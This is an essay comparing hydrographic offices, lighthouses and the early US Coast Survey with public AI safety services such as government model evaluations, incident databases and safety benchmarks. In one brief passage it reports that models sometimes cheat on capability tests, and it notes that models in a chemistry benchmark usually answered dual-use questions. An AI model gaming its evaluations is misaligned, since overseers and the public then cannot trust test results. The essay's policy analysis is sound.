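# State hydrographic and survey agencies as a precedent for public AI safety services

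## What a hydrographic office does and which AI safety services are public

A hydrographic office is a state body that surveys waters and publishes and maintains nautical charts, the maps ships use to navigate. Governments began doing this work in the eighteenth century, and today most coastal states either have such an office or rely on another country's. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO) fulfils the charting responsibilities of 63 other coastal states, according to its *How we support Safety of Life at Sea*.

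In the 2020s several governments began testing artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and publishing some of what they find. Other bodies, some of them private, keep open records of the harm that AI systems have done, or release data that developers can use to make models safer. This work looks similar to charting because somebody finds a hazard once, at some expense, and everybody else can then avoid it. How far the similarity goes is harder to judge. The facts on each side are on record, but no published work seems to compare the two in depth, so the comparison is inference throughout.

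### From a rock to a ship's bridge

On 29 September 2025 the harbourmaster told boats to take care in Port Underwood, an inlet at the north-eastern end of New Zealand's South Island, because the vessel Pekapeka was about to start a hydrographic survey (Cruise Guide, *Harbour Notice 20-2025*, 2025). A hydrographic survey systematically measures the depth and shape of the seabed. Otago Daily Times' *Charting the ocean depths* describes how the boat slowly criss-crosses an area with multibeam echo-sounders, building up a three-dimensional picture of the bottom from the echoes. Each measured depth is called a sounding. Surveyors state soundings relative to chart datum, a fixed level close to the lowest tide, so that the depth on a chart is roughly the least water a ship will find.

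New Zealand's hydrographic office is part of a government department, Toitū Te Whenua Land Information New Zealand (LINZ). LINZ is responsible for the surveying and the charts but hires contractors for fieldwork. At Port Underwood, it credited the data to a survey firm, Ocean Infinity. Spatial Source's *Hydrographic survey underway in NZ's Bay of Plenty* describes the same arrangement on another stretch of coast.

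The survey was still under way when it found rocks that were not on the chart. On the evening of 24 October the harbourmaster issued a warning, preserved in Cruise Guide's *Uncharted Rocks off Port Underwood* (2025), of rocks at 6 m below chart datum "and potentially shallower". An update a week later listed more rocks about 450 m to the north, the shallowest at 1.22 m.

LINZ followed on 14 November with *NZ 65(P)/25* (2025), a Notice to Mariners. Such a notice is an official correction to a published chart, and the P marks this one as preliminary. It listed two rocks, at depths of 2.3 m and 6.0 m, and named the two charts affected. On 23 January 2026 LINZ cancelled that notice and issued a fuller one, *NZ 23(P)/26* (2026), which listed an islet and eleven rocks and added a third chart. It revised the depth of the 6.0 m rock to 1.7 m, shallow enough for a yacht drawing two metres to hit at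 the lowest tides.

Updating the chart itself is slow. In both notices LINZ promised charting action "in due course", and it warns mariners in general that a new survey may take some months to appear fully on the published charts. LINZ does not alter charts for preliminary notices before selling them, so navigators pencil in the corrections on receipt. One of the affected charts, NZ 615, evidently still had no permanent correction for the rocks in August 2026, almost ten months after the harbourmaster's first warning. In LINZ's *New Zealand Notices to Mariners* (2026), the fortnightly edition of 21 August, a new correction to that chart lists the previous one as 30/26. That previous correction, LINZ's *NZ 30/26* (2026), concerned a marine farm, and before it the chart had last changed in August 2025, when the survey had not begun.

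A ship's officer who uses a paper chart corrects it from the notices. An officer who uses a screen loads updates to the electronic navigational chart (ENC), the official digital chart data that a government issues or authorises, into the ship's chart display. LINZ updates its ENCs weekly and gives them to mariners free of charge, according to its *New Zealand Charting and Notices to Mariners* (2026). ENCs used in an approved display also meet the chart-carriage rules of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which obliges states to provide charts and ships to carry them. LINZ says that some of its source data are old or poor, and that the mariner must be the final judge of how far to rely on a chart.

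Any mariner who finds a new danger can also report it to LINZ on a standard form, the hydrographic note. In UKHO's *How AI can assist in hydrographic workflows* (2026), a data scientist there explains that UKHO receives notices from offices around the world, often as PDF files, and has started to use language models to extract the changes. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets standards, including common formats that help with this, but it "enforces no rules or regulations", according to Canadian Coast Guard's *The International Hydrographic Organization*.

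Other agencies do similar work on land. Ordnance Survey maps Great Britain, and the United States Geological Survey (USGS) maps terrain and rock and monitors hazards such as earthquakes. Like a hydrographic office, each takes measurements that many users share and has to keep revising what it publishes.

### Four separate jobs

A hydrographic office finds rocks and marks them on charts. Separate bodies usually handle the related jobs: a lighthouse authority lights the rocks, a maritime regulator punishes captains who sail too near them, and an accident investigator works out why a ship hit one.

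| Job | New Zealand | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and charts | LINZ | Canadian Hydrographic Service | UK Hydrographic Office |
| Lights and buoys | Maritime New Zealand | Canadian Coast Guard | Trinity House (England and Wales) |
| Rules for ships | Maritime New Zealand | Transport Canada | Maritime and Coastguard Agency |
| Accident investigation | Transport Accident Investigation Commission | Transportation Safety Board | Marine Accident Investigation Branch |

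Some agencies do more than one of these jobs. In New Zealand, one agency writes the chart-carriage rules and takes reports of faulty lights. In Canada, the title page of the Canadian Coast Guard's *Notices to Mariners* (2026) shows that the coast guard branch that looks after aids to navigation also publishes the monthly corrections, although the hydrographic service decides what goes on a chart. But in all three countries, the investigator is separate from the chart-maker.

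A Canadian accident shows the drawbacks and benefits of the division. On 27 August 2010 the cruise ship Clipper Adventurer, with 128 passengers aboard, ran onto a shoal in the Arctic at nearly 14 knots. Nobody was hurt. A coast guard ship had found the shoal in September 2007 and measured 3.3 m of water where the chart gave 29 m, and the coast guard had broadcast a warning. The Canadian Hydrographic Service judged the soundings too poor for a permanent correction and planned a proper survey, but found no opportunity to do it in 2009. The ship's managers paid for a service that kept their charts up to date, but it covered only the hydrographic corrections and not the coast guard's warnings. The bridge team therefore had an officially current chart but did not know about the shoal. This account comes from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M10H0006*. The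 hydrographic service corrected the chart on 8 October, six weeks after the grounding.

If one agency had handled both warnings and charts, the shoal might have appeared on the chart sooner, which is a real drawback of separation. But because the Transportation Safety Board was separate from the hydrographic service, it could examine the service's practice without having to report on itself. It found that the 2007 report, which came from a reliable source, had met the IHO's criteria even though it fell short of what the service's regional office demanded.

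Independent investigation protects the chart-maker too. In January 2017 the passenger ship L'Austral hit a rock at the Snares Islands, south of New Zealand. Although the rock was uncharted, the Transport Accident Investigation Commission found in *Passenger vessel L'Austral contact with rock Snares Islands, 9 January 2017* that the ship had strayed into a 300-metre zone where it had no permission to be, and that the crew were not monitoring its position adequately. Few shipowners would have believed that conclusion if it had come from the hydrographic office. In *Final report MO-2017-201*, the Commission describes its purpose as finding causes so that similar accidents do not recur, and says it is inappropriate to use its reports to assign blame.

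The four jobs have rough counterparts in AI. The hydrographic office's counterpart tests models and publishes the results. A second body writes binding rules for developers, and a third reconstructs what went wrong after an AI system has done damage. The lighthouse authority is the hardest to match. Its closest counterpart is probably whoever keeps a shared safeguard running while models are in use, such as a service that alerts companies to an attack in progress. Proposals for an AI safety agency often give all four jobs to one body. The maritime record doesn't prove that this is a mistake, since small countries combine some of these jobs and manage, but it gives a reason to keep at least the investigator separate.

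### The AI services and who provides them

Three kinds of AI service resemble what a hydrographic office publishes.

The first is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same questions. Others, such as uplift studies, need human participants. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The US government's testers published a draft guide to these studies in November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it.

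The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models, in some cases before their release and jointly with its American counterpart. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect.

That counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and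 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

It is uncertain how much of this work the American public gets to see. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too strong as a general statement, because the uplift draft appeared a fortnight later. But apart from a joint exercise with UK AISI, the 2026 assessments of named models on NIST's list of the centre's output are of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3). This is a little like a hydrographic office selling charts of foreign waters while withholding those of its own coast.

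By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate their models itself, and developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it. It is like a maritime regulator that can do its own surveying and receives accident reports.

The second service is the AI incident database, an organised record of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Two are open to everyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news reports. The AI Incident Database is run privately by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and takes submissions from the public. By September 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1,697. Recent entries include a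 medical note-taking program that reportedly wrote a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's record, and two American police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to follow women they knew. One of those officers, in Kansas, was in the news in October 2022, but the database lists the report under September 2026. Such a delay is tolerable for historical research but would not be for navigation at sea.

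The third is the safety dataset, a collection of examples for training or testing models to behave safely. It might consist of harmful requests labelled by whether a model should refuse, or records of AI agents at work in which reviewers have marked misconduct. Developers, universities and non-profits release most of these datasets, and governments release few. The nearest government equivalent is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a programme of July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). These tests mostly measure performance rather than safety, and because the data is exclusive, it is not available for every developer to download.

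The word "public" can therefore mean that the state is responsible for a service or that anyone may use it. A nautical chart is public in both senses, but an AI safety service may be public in just one. The AI Incident Database is open to anyone, but no state is responsible for it. The state is responsible for NIST's exclusive test data, but the data is not open to everyone. An evaluation that a government institute runs and shares with no one but the developer is public only in its funding.

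### A test for the comparison

The resemblance between charts and AI evaluations proves very little, because each maritime arrangement that worked depended on some condition that AI may not meet. The test for each part of the comparison is therefore whether AI meets the condition that made the maritime arrangement work. If it does, the maritime experience is a reason to copy the arrangement. An arrangement that fails this test may still be a good idea for AI, but it needs some other argument. In a middle case, the condition does not yet hold for AI, but a government or a developer could bring it about.

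The published depth of the rock at Port Underwood changed from 6.0 m to 1.7 m in ten weeks. Rock doesn't shift as sandbanks do, so the later figure was the better measurement, and ships will be able to use it for decades. A measurement stays useful for that long only if the thing measured doesn't change.

AI meets this condition only in part. Suppose a model does better on a test of dangerous abilities in March than it did in January. The testers may have become better at drawing those abilities out, which is the case that resembles the rock. But the developer may have altered the model in between, or the model may have cheated on the test, a problem common enough that CAISI has published research on it. Models with open weights are the most like the rock, because their developers have released the files of numbers that make them work. Anyone can test the same file of GLM-5.2 next year and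 expect the same model, even if some users have modified their own copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it at any time without changing its name. On this condition, charting is a good precedent for published evaluations of open-weight models, but a weaker one for other models until developers label each version and keep the old ones available for testing.

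## Deciding whether the state should provide the information

A measurement that stays useful for decades is worth paying for, but that doesn't mean a government should pay for it. Britain had no hydrographic office for most of the eighteenth century, and ships' officers relied on charts sold by private publishers.

### The private chart trade

The private chart trade was large. In 1807 the Admiralty, the board that ran the Royal Navy, ordered a complete set of the charts published in England. Morris (1995), in *The Royal Naval Hydrographic Service 1795-1995*, puts the purchase at over a thousand charts. Trading companies also had their own chart-makers. The East India Company, which ran much of Britain's trade with Asia, employed the hydrographer Alexander Dalrymple. As late as the 1820s, London's chart-sellers received foreign governments' charts more reliably than the Admiralty did, and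 Webb (2010), in *Foundations for "International Cooperation in the Field of Hydrography"*, describes the Admiralty's embarrassment about it.

Chart publishers seldom went to sea to measure. They compiled charts from older charts, captains' journals and travellers' accounts, and repeated any errors in the older charts. *Blunt v. Patten*, decided in 1828 by the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York, describes one long-lasting error. Edmund March Blunt sold charts, and his family published the American Coast Pilot, a book of sailing directions. Every chart before his put the South Shoal of Nantucket, off Massachusetts, at latitude 40°44′. In 1821 Blunt paid for a survey, which found the shoal at 41°04′, about 20 nautical miles further north. When a rival, Richard Patten, published a chart with the shoal in the new position, Blunt sued him for copying.

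In his defence, Patten said that he had the position from a Captain Matlock, who swore that a British naval officer had given it to him in 1805 and that he had steered by it ever since. The jury still decided that Patten had copied Blunt. But if Matlock was telling the truth about himself, at least one captain had known for sixteen years that the charts on sale were dangerously wrong. He had no duty to tell a publisher, and no publisher had a duty to ask him or to warn customers who had already bought the chart.

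Blunt is also the exception that supports the case for private provision. He found a serious error at his own expense and corrected it. He also had Georges Bank, a large fishing ground east of Cape Cod, surveyed because earlier charts described it badly. Congress had ordered a survey of the American coast in 1807, mainly to help merchant shipping, but fourteen years later a private publisher was still supplying surveys that the government had not.

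### Why governments set up offices

The earliest hydrographic offices were set up to store and organise charts. France founded its Dépôt, which kept the navy's charts and plans, in 1720, and Denmark followed in 1785. Poul Løwenørn, who founded the Danish office, had served in the French navy from 1776 to 1782 and, according to Webb, modelled his office on what he had seen there.

Britain was the third country to set up a hydrographic office, and did so in the middle of a war. In the wars of the eighteenth century, the Royal Navy had lost more ships to wreck and stranding than to the enemy. Naval officers had made surveys, but nobody had the job of publishing them, and Morris describes the manuscripts gathering dust in cupboards in the Admiralty's attics. After many petitions, the king signed an order creating the office on 12 August 1795, and the next day the Admiralty appointed Dalrymple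 to run it.

The order gave no instructions about surveying. Dalrymple was to supply the fleet by buying charts from publishers or compiling them from material the Admiralty already had, according to SNAC's *Great Britain Admiralty Hydrographic Department*, an archival guide. Sorting that material took him years. He published his first chart, of an anchorage in Quiberon Bay on the French coast, in November 1800, and production remained slow. In 1807 the Admiralty tried to speed up the supply by telling him to buy every chart on the market and pick the best for the fleet. Dalrymple bought a thousand charts but said he was not qualified to choose among them. A committee of three naval officers chose instead, and the Admiralty dismissed him in May 1808.

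His successor, Thomas Hurd, asked for a ship in June 1809 to fix the positions of the "numerous dangers" along England's east coast, and the Admiralty sent a gun-brig that summer. Until then, Britain's hydrographic office had gone almost fourteen years without ordering a survey. It had competed with private publishers at compiling charts, which they already did well, and neglected the surveys they left undone. The National Library of Scotland's *Admiralty Charts of Scottish coasts, 1795-1963* notes that private surveyors and publishers continued to dominate chart production in the early nineteenth century.

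Official charts eventually won out over private ones. After Hurd opened them to public sale, private firms had to compete with them, and most of what the leading firm, Imray, issued between 1870 and 1899 was either a revision of its own old charts or a copy of the Admiralty's. Geographicus, a map dealer, attributes the firm's decline to official charts that were both cheaper and more up to date. The lower price is weak evidence for state provision, because taxpayers had already paid for the surveys and no private firm that had to recover such a cost could have matched it. Being more up to date is better evidence. The entry *Blueback chart* on Kris Yotam's wiki (bluebacks were the private charts, named after their paper backing) credits the government's regular Notices to Mariners with making official charts more reliable. A permanent office that receives reports from a whole navy can keep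 issuing corrections more easily than a shop can.

### Is a chart a public good?

These governments justified their offices without economic theory, but their successors do use it, usually when they ask for money. A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Private firms will supply too little of it because people can use it without paying, which gives the state a reason to intervene. Connon and Nairn, in *Economic Impact of Hydrographic Surveys*, call the nautical chart a noteworthy example. They argue that one mariner's use of a chart doesn't impair another's, and that nobody can prevent a member of the public from using the information. They add that nobody can opt out of the benefits.

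The claim about sharing is right. A thousand ships can steer by the same sounding and it is as good as before.

Copyright has been used to exclude people from navigational information, so the claim that they cannot be excluded is wrong as it stands. *A Game Map*, a history of copyright in maps, records that in 1767 the British Parliament gave publishers the exclusive right to print any "Map, Chart or Plan" for twenty-eight years. American law protected charts too. In *Blunt v. Patten*, both sides agreed that the South Shoal lay at 41°04′, but the court still forbade Patten to publish his chart and ordered him to hand over every copy for destruction.

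Connon and Nairn are partly right, though, because the court protected only Blunt's chart. The judge held that the shoal itself was open for everyone to examine, so anyone could survey it and publish the same position. An older English case, Sayre v. Moore, went further. The plaintiffs had spent between £3,000 and £4,000 on materials for four charts. Moore took the body of his own chart from theirs and corrected their latitudes and soundings. The judge, Lord Mansfield, told the jury that anyone publishing a chart could draw on all earlier ones. "If an erroneous chart be made, God forbid it should not be corrected," he said, and the jury found for Moore.

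That was surely the right result for sailors, but it weakened publishers' incentive to survey. Copyright protected a publisher's engraving much better than it protected the location of a shoal, even though finding the shoal was the expensive part. A sensible publisher would spend his money on engraving and compiling and leave surveying to others, and most did roughly that. So the market failure was much greater for surveys than for charts.

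Governments also partly decide how far non-payers can be shut out. *Consumer Perceived Economic Value of Electronic Charts* (Huang, 2004) reports that the United States doesn't claim copyright in its survey data, so anyone may reproduce them, and that commercial chart-makers set their prices without regard to what the surveys cost. A government that treats its charts this way has made them non-excludable, so it can't then use non-excludability as the reason it had to produce them.

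A skipper can choose not to use a chart, but people who never buy charts, such as passengers or villagers whose beach stays clean because a tanker missed a reef, cannot opt out of the benefits of good surveys. Chart-sellers have no way to charge them for those benefits. This seems a better argument for public funding than the one about excluding mariners.

### The quarrel over lighthouses

Economists have mostly used the example of the lighthouse to argue about whether the state should provide this kind of information. A lighthouse is even harder to charge for than a chart, because a shopkeeper can refuse to hand over a chart but every ship in sight can see the light. If private owners could make a living from lighthouses, the difficulty of charging can't be what justifies state charts.

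The economist Paul Samuelson held that no businessman could build a lighthouse for profit, and that even an owner who could charge every passing ship ought not to, because serving one more ship costs nothing and any ship that the toll keeps away is a loss to society. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, pointed out that neither Samuelson nor his predecessors had studied how lighthouses were run, and did so himself. Between 1610 and 1675 Trinity House, the seamen's guild in charge of England's seamarks, built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in England and Wales in 1820. Some owners grew rich. After Parliament decided in 1836 to put every English lighthouse under Trinity House, the owners of one on the Skerries rocks received £445,000 for it. Coase replied to Samuelson's worry about lost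 traffic that the tolls were too small a part of a voyage's cost to deter many ships, and that shipowners who pay for a service watch its spending closely. He concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with the government's role limited to establishing and enforcing property rights.

Coase's critics dispute the word "limited". A would-be builder needed a patent from the Crown, or later an Act of Parliament, and this document fixed the toll. Agents in the ports, often customs officials, collected it from every ship that they presumed had passed the light, even if the captain thought the lighthouse useless. In the best-known reply to Coase, *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993), van Zandt argues that private owners could supply lights only because the state made ships pay in port. A post on the blog Organizations and Markets, *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?*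 (2006), likens the lighthouses to the East India Company rather than to free enterprise. In *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, Elodie Bertrand uses Coase's own method of historical case studies to argue against his conclusion. In her view, the mixture of private owners and public powers encouraged corruption, bad service and high costs.

The critics are right on the main point, because a compulsory toll at a rate set by the Crown is close to a tax, whoever keeps the money. But one case supports Coase's defenders. In 1731 private operators moored a lightship, a vessel carrying a light, at the Nore in the Thames estuary. Candela and Geloso, in *The Lightship in Economics* (2018), find that it made a profit without the state's help in collecting payment, and that Trinity House later crowded out private lightships. They conclude that government obstructed a market that would otherwise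 have grown. The Nore is a real counterexample, but conditions there were favourable. It lay on the route in and out of London, so an operator could expect the same ships to pass repeatedly, unlike at a reef in the open sea.

The answer also changed with the technology. The historian Theresa Levitt, quoted in Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020), describes how the mirrors of the 1780s and the Fresnel lenses of the 1820s each made lights more than ten times brighter. Only then could ships on the open coast reliably see a lighthouse from a safe distance, which changed the purpose, cost and financing of lighthouses. To an economist, a dim lamp and a beam visible for twenty miles are different goods, even at the same site.

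Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, compared the lights of 1831 and found that Trinity House charged lower dues than private owners and spent less on collecting them, after allowing for location and type of light. Trinity House's size explains some of this, because one agent in a port could collect for many lights with little more effort than for one. Scrutiny probably explains some of it too, since Trinity House had cut its dues after a parliamentary inquiry in 1822. The cheapest lights to maintain, however, belonged to harbour authorities, which ran them alongside docks and piers and charged ships on arrival.

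Private provision is possible, but private lighthouses usually depended on powers that the state had lent. Anyone who proposes a private safety service should say which state powers it would need.

### Who should test AI models?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make the economic case for public funding of AI benchmarks. They treat a benchmark score as an imperfect signal of a model's true quality:

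score = quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is anything that shifts a model's score predictably, such as having seen the questions during training. Validity measures how well the benchmark distinguishes between models. If validity halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. Validity falls over time because a question is informative only when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage. Once they all answer it correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them and has to be replaced with a harder one. Fewer people are expert enough to write harder questions, so keeping a benchmark valid costs more as models improve.

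A private producer bears this cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, since regulators, customers and the public all use the scores. If that fraction is one fifth, the producer will stop spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars' worth of better measurement. Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should fund independent evaluation institutes, modeled on NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

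The decay is real in at least one important field. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit research organisation RAND, finds that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although a harder group still separates the models. The underinvestment is less well established. Esposito and Zhang assume that producers capture only part of the benefit, and they leave the size of that part as an open question. Their wage data show that the premium experts earn over their usual pay is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Hard questions are therefore expensive, but this does not show that the market supplies too few of them. The data also come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts.

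There is a more basic difficulty, which Connon and Nairn also ran into. Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark used as a public standard as non-rival and non-excludable, but they also want its live questions kept secret so that developers can't train on them. A secret test is excludable by design. It is also partly rival, because each exposure of the questions risks making them less useful to the next tester, whereas reading a chart doesn't make it less useful to anyone else. The test's result, however, is like a sounding. If a government establishes that a particular version of a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, everybody can use that finding and nobody uses it up. The argument for public money is therefore strongest for results that will be published, and much weaker for a test whose results only the developer and a few officials will see.

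Results must also carry over from one user to another, as a charted depth does for every ship. Relins and Birks (2026), writing about British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that most of what general-purpose models produce has no settled standard of correctness, so findings from one use generalise poorly to another. They want police forces to pause operational use of such models until a national body with independence and authority has produced adequate evidence. But if they are right about how poorly findings generalise, that body would have to test the models separately on witness summaries, intelligence reports and safeguarding referrals. This is more like inspecting ships one at a time than charting a coast. It may well be worth doing, but hydrographic offices are not much of a precedent for it. Tests for dangerous abilities come closer, since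 a model's knowledge of chemical weapons matters to everyone, whichever product the model is in.

There are good arguments for leaving the work to companies and non-profits. They employ people who know how to build tests, and they can act when officials won't, as the lighthouse builders did while Trinity House did nothing. A state office may also have its own reasons not to publish. The American government's published assessments of named models are mostly of Chinese ones, so outside evaluators are the public's main source of information about the rest. Several evaluators can also catch one another's mistakes. And founding a public body doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, as Dalrymple's office showed.

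Chart buyers usually wanted accuracy because an error could drown them, but an AI evaluation may be paid for by the developer whose model is being tested, and that developer wants a good score. Esposito and Zhang include this incentive in their model and find that the more a score matters for sales or regulation, the more a firm gains by influencing the benchmark. A firm can do this without falsifying anything, by getting abilities that make its model look good included and embarrassing ones left out. Chart-sellers copied each other's errors to save money, but their customers had little reason to want a rock left off the chart. On this point, AI evaluation is in a worse position than charting was. This calls for funding that doesn't come from the developer, or rules that stop the developer from choosing the examiner, but it doesn't require civil servants to write the tests.

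A recent American benchmark combines public and private work. DualChem, which the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale developed the benchmark with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale keeps the data out of circulation so that models can't learn the answers. The roughly 30 models it tested were right about half the time on average, and the best reached about 67%, so the questions are still hard enough to be informative. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

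That last finding is unfavourable to developers, which is some evidence that a company can publish unwelcome results when a government is its partner. The division of labour also resembles the one between LINZ and its survey contractors. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decisions but that Scale "could easily" build such tests in any field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in that claim, and the first such test took twenty months from the announcement of the partnership. Still, a government that lacks chemists and test-writers gets a benchmark sooner by contracting them than by waiting until it has its own staff.

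Joint work of this kind needs a clear agreement about who owns what, as Blunt's lawsuit shows. The navy had sent a schooner to help with his survey of Georges Bank, and a government office in Washington held a copy of the resulting chart, with a title that presented it as the navy's own work. Patten said he had copied it there, believing it was a public document. Blunt's side swore that the navy had agreed to leave all the profit to Blunt, and he won, so the public could not freely use a survey for which it had supplied the ship. A government that pays for part of a benchmark should settle beforehand that it may publish the results, and who will write new questions when models can answer the old ones.

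## Choosing the department that runs the service

In 1818 Congress halted the federal survey of the American coast by barring civilians from the work. The survey was still halted in 1821, when Edmund Blunt paid for his own survey of the South Shoal. The agency that became the US Coast Survey moved between departments several times in its early decades, and each move provides some evidence about which part of a government should run such a service.

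### Hassler's plan and the law of 1818

The act of 1807 left the choice of staff open. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, quotes the act's instruction to the president "to cause proper and intelligent persons to be employed". President Thomas Jefferson received several proposals and chose the one from Ferdinand Hassler, a Swiss mathematician who had emigrated to America.

Hassler wanted to use triangulation. A surveyor measures one line on the ground, the baseline, as exactly as possible, and then measures the angle at each end of it between the line and a distant landmark. If those angles are A and B, trigonometry gives the side opposite A:

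side = baseline × sin A ÷ sin (A + B)

That side then serves as the baseline of the next triangle, and so on along the coast. Every length in the chain is proportional to the first baseline, so an error there carries through to all the others, which is why Hassler insisted on costly instruments. The cheaper alternative was to fix each place separately by comparing its local time with a clock set to the time at another place. But a clock that is four seconds wrong puts a place at New York's latitude about 1.4 km too far east or west.

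Nobody in the United States made the instruments Hassler needed, so he went to Britain to have them built, and the War of 1812 delayed his return until 1815. He began surveying New York Harbor in 1817, according to *What is the history of U.S. chart-making?* by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which makes America's charts today. By the end of that year, ten years after the act, he had linked parts of Connecticut, New York and New Jersey by triangulation, but Congress still had no chart.

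In April 1818 Congress passed a law, without debate, that restricted the coast survey to members of the armed forces, and Hassler had to leave. Old World Auctions' *Establishing the U.S. Coast Survey* (2024) reports that he blamed a naval chaplain, Chever Felch, for promoting the law in Congress and for trying to set up a hydrographic corps in the Navy. Hassler had just lost his job and may have been biased, but he may also have been right. *Charting Our Destiny*, a history of the agency, mentions the armed services' hostility to a science agency under a civilian. It also attributes the survey's poor start to a belief that it had little to show for the money and to legislators' ignorance of what surveying a long coast involved.

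Complaints about the survey's cost continued after it ended, and they were badly exaggerated. In May 1832 Representative Aaron Ward of New York told the House that Hassler had spent more than $200,000 and over ten years on meagre results. Hassler replied in a newspaper with his accounts. He had spent $55,631.02, about two thirds of it on getting the instruments, and the fieldwork had lasted seven months and eight days. Ward agreed to correct his statement after seeing the details, according to a history on the NOAA Central Library website.

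After 1818 the Navy was responsible for charting the coast, but it produced only a few local charts. Even Samuel Southard, the Secretary of the Navy, judged its sporadic charting useless in 1828, according to Sea History (2007). These fourteen years weren't a fair trial of military control, because Congress had removed the civilians without creating a naval body to replace them, and the Navy had no charting office until 1830. When Hassler went to collect his instruments in 1832, he found some with Army engineers and others on a survey of Massachusetts. Officials were using several as office decorations, and some were broken beyond repair. The period shows the risk of giving a technical job to a department that has neither the staff nor much wish to do it.

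### Back to the Treasury, and on to the Navy

Hassler returned to government science through the customs service. In November 1830 he became the first superintendent of the Office of Weights and Measures, appointed to compare the standards that different customs houses used to assess duties. The work started late because his instruments were lost when the ship carrying them to Washington ran onto an uncharted shoal in Chesapeake Bay.

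Ferdinand Hassler kept his post as head of the weights and measures office, for no extra pay, when he took charge of the Coast Survey again in 1832. The office developed alongside the survey until 1901, when Congress turned it into the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. America's AI testing centre is part of NIST, so it sits inside an offshoot of the country's hydrographic office. This shared history is no reason to run the two alike, but the centre's parent agency does have a long record of careful measurement.

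A law of 10 July 1832 allowed civilians to work on the Coast Survey again. The federal statutes, as later compiled in *Title 56 The Coast Survey*, let the president employ soldiers, sailors and "such astronomers and other persons" as he thought proper. The survey went to the Treasury, although Hassler had wanted it in the State Department under Edward Livingston, his main supporter in the cabinet. In February 1833 somebody proposed putting it under a committee from the Treasury, War and Navy departments. Hassler told Livingston that no committee could do such work and that he would resign if one were appointed. The proposal went no further, probably thanks to Livingston.

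Livingston left the cabinet that spring. In March 1834 the Treasury Secretary, Roger Taney, told Hassler in his only letter to him that the survey now belonged to the Navy Department. Hassler resigned two days later. He argued that army and navy officers never worked well under each other, and that other countries had therefore chosen a man of science from outside both services to direct their surveys. President Andrew Jackson promised to prevent such clashes, and Hassler withdrew his resignation.

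His fears proved groundless. Civilians, soldiers and sailors worked together with little friction, and the Navy Department hardly interfered with his methods, though its administrative rules irritated him. The Coast Survey started taking soundings in 1834. It produced its first nautical chart, of Bridgeport Harbor in Connecticut, in 1835, twenty-eight years after the act and while the Navy was in charge. The survey went back to the Treasury in 1836.

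The Navy ran the survey in both 1818 and 1834, but in 1834 the survey kept Hassler, its civilian head, along with its instruments and the assistants he had hired and trained under the Treasury. The Treasury therefore deserves some of the credit, but the comparison still suggests that the rules on who could be employed affected the survey's output more than the choice of department did.

An 1843 reorganisation plan formalised this mixture, placing civilian assistants and officers from both services under a civilian superintendent. Naval officers commanded many of the survey's ships. The survey got experienced seamen, and the Navy got officers who knew the coast, a benefit Hassler had pointed out years before. He died later in 1843, and another civilian scientist, Alexander Dallas Bache, succeeded him.

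### The Allison Commission

The quarrel resumed forty years later. By then the Navy had its own Hydrographic Office, and both that office and the Coast Survey, renamed the Coast and Geodetic Survey in 1878, claimed the charting of offshore waters. In 1884 Congress set up a bipartisan joint committee under Senator William Allison of Iowa to examine the two agencies, along with the Geological Survey and the Army's Signal Service, which ran the weather service. Its aim was "to secure greater efficiency and economy of administration", according to the subtitle of Powell's *On the organization of scientific work of the general government*, extracts from the testimony, published in 1886. According to Kevles's *Allison Commission*, the committee also investigated a charge that three of the agencies were doing abstract research with no practical use.

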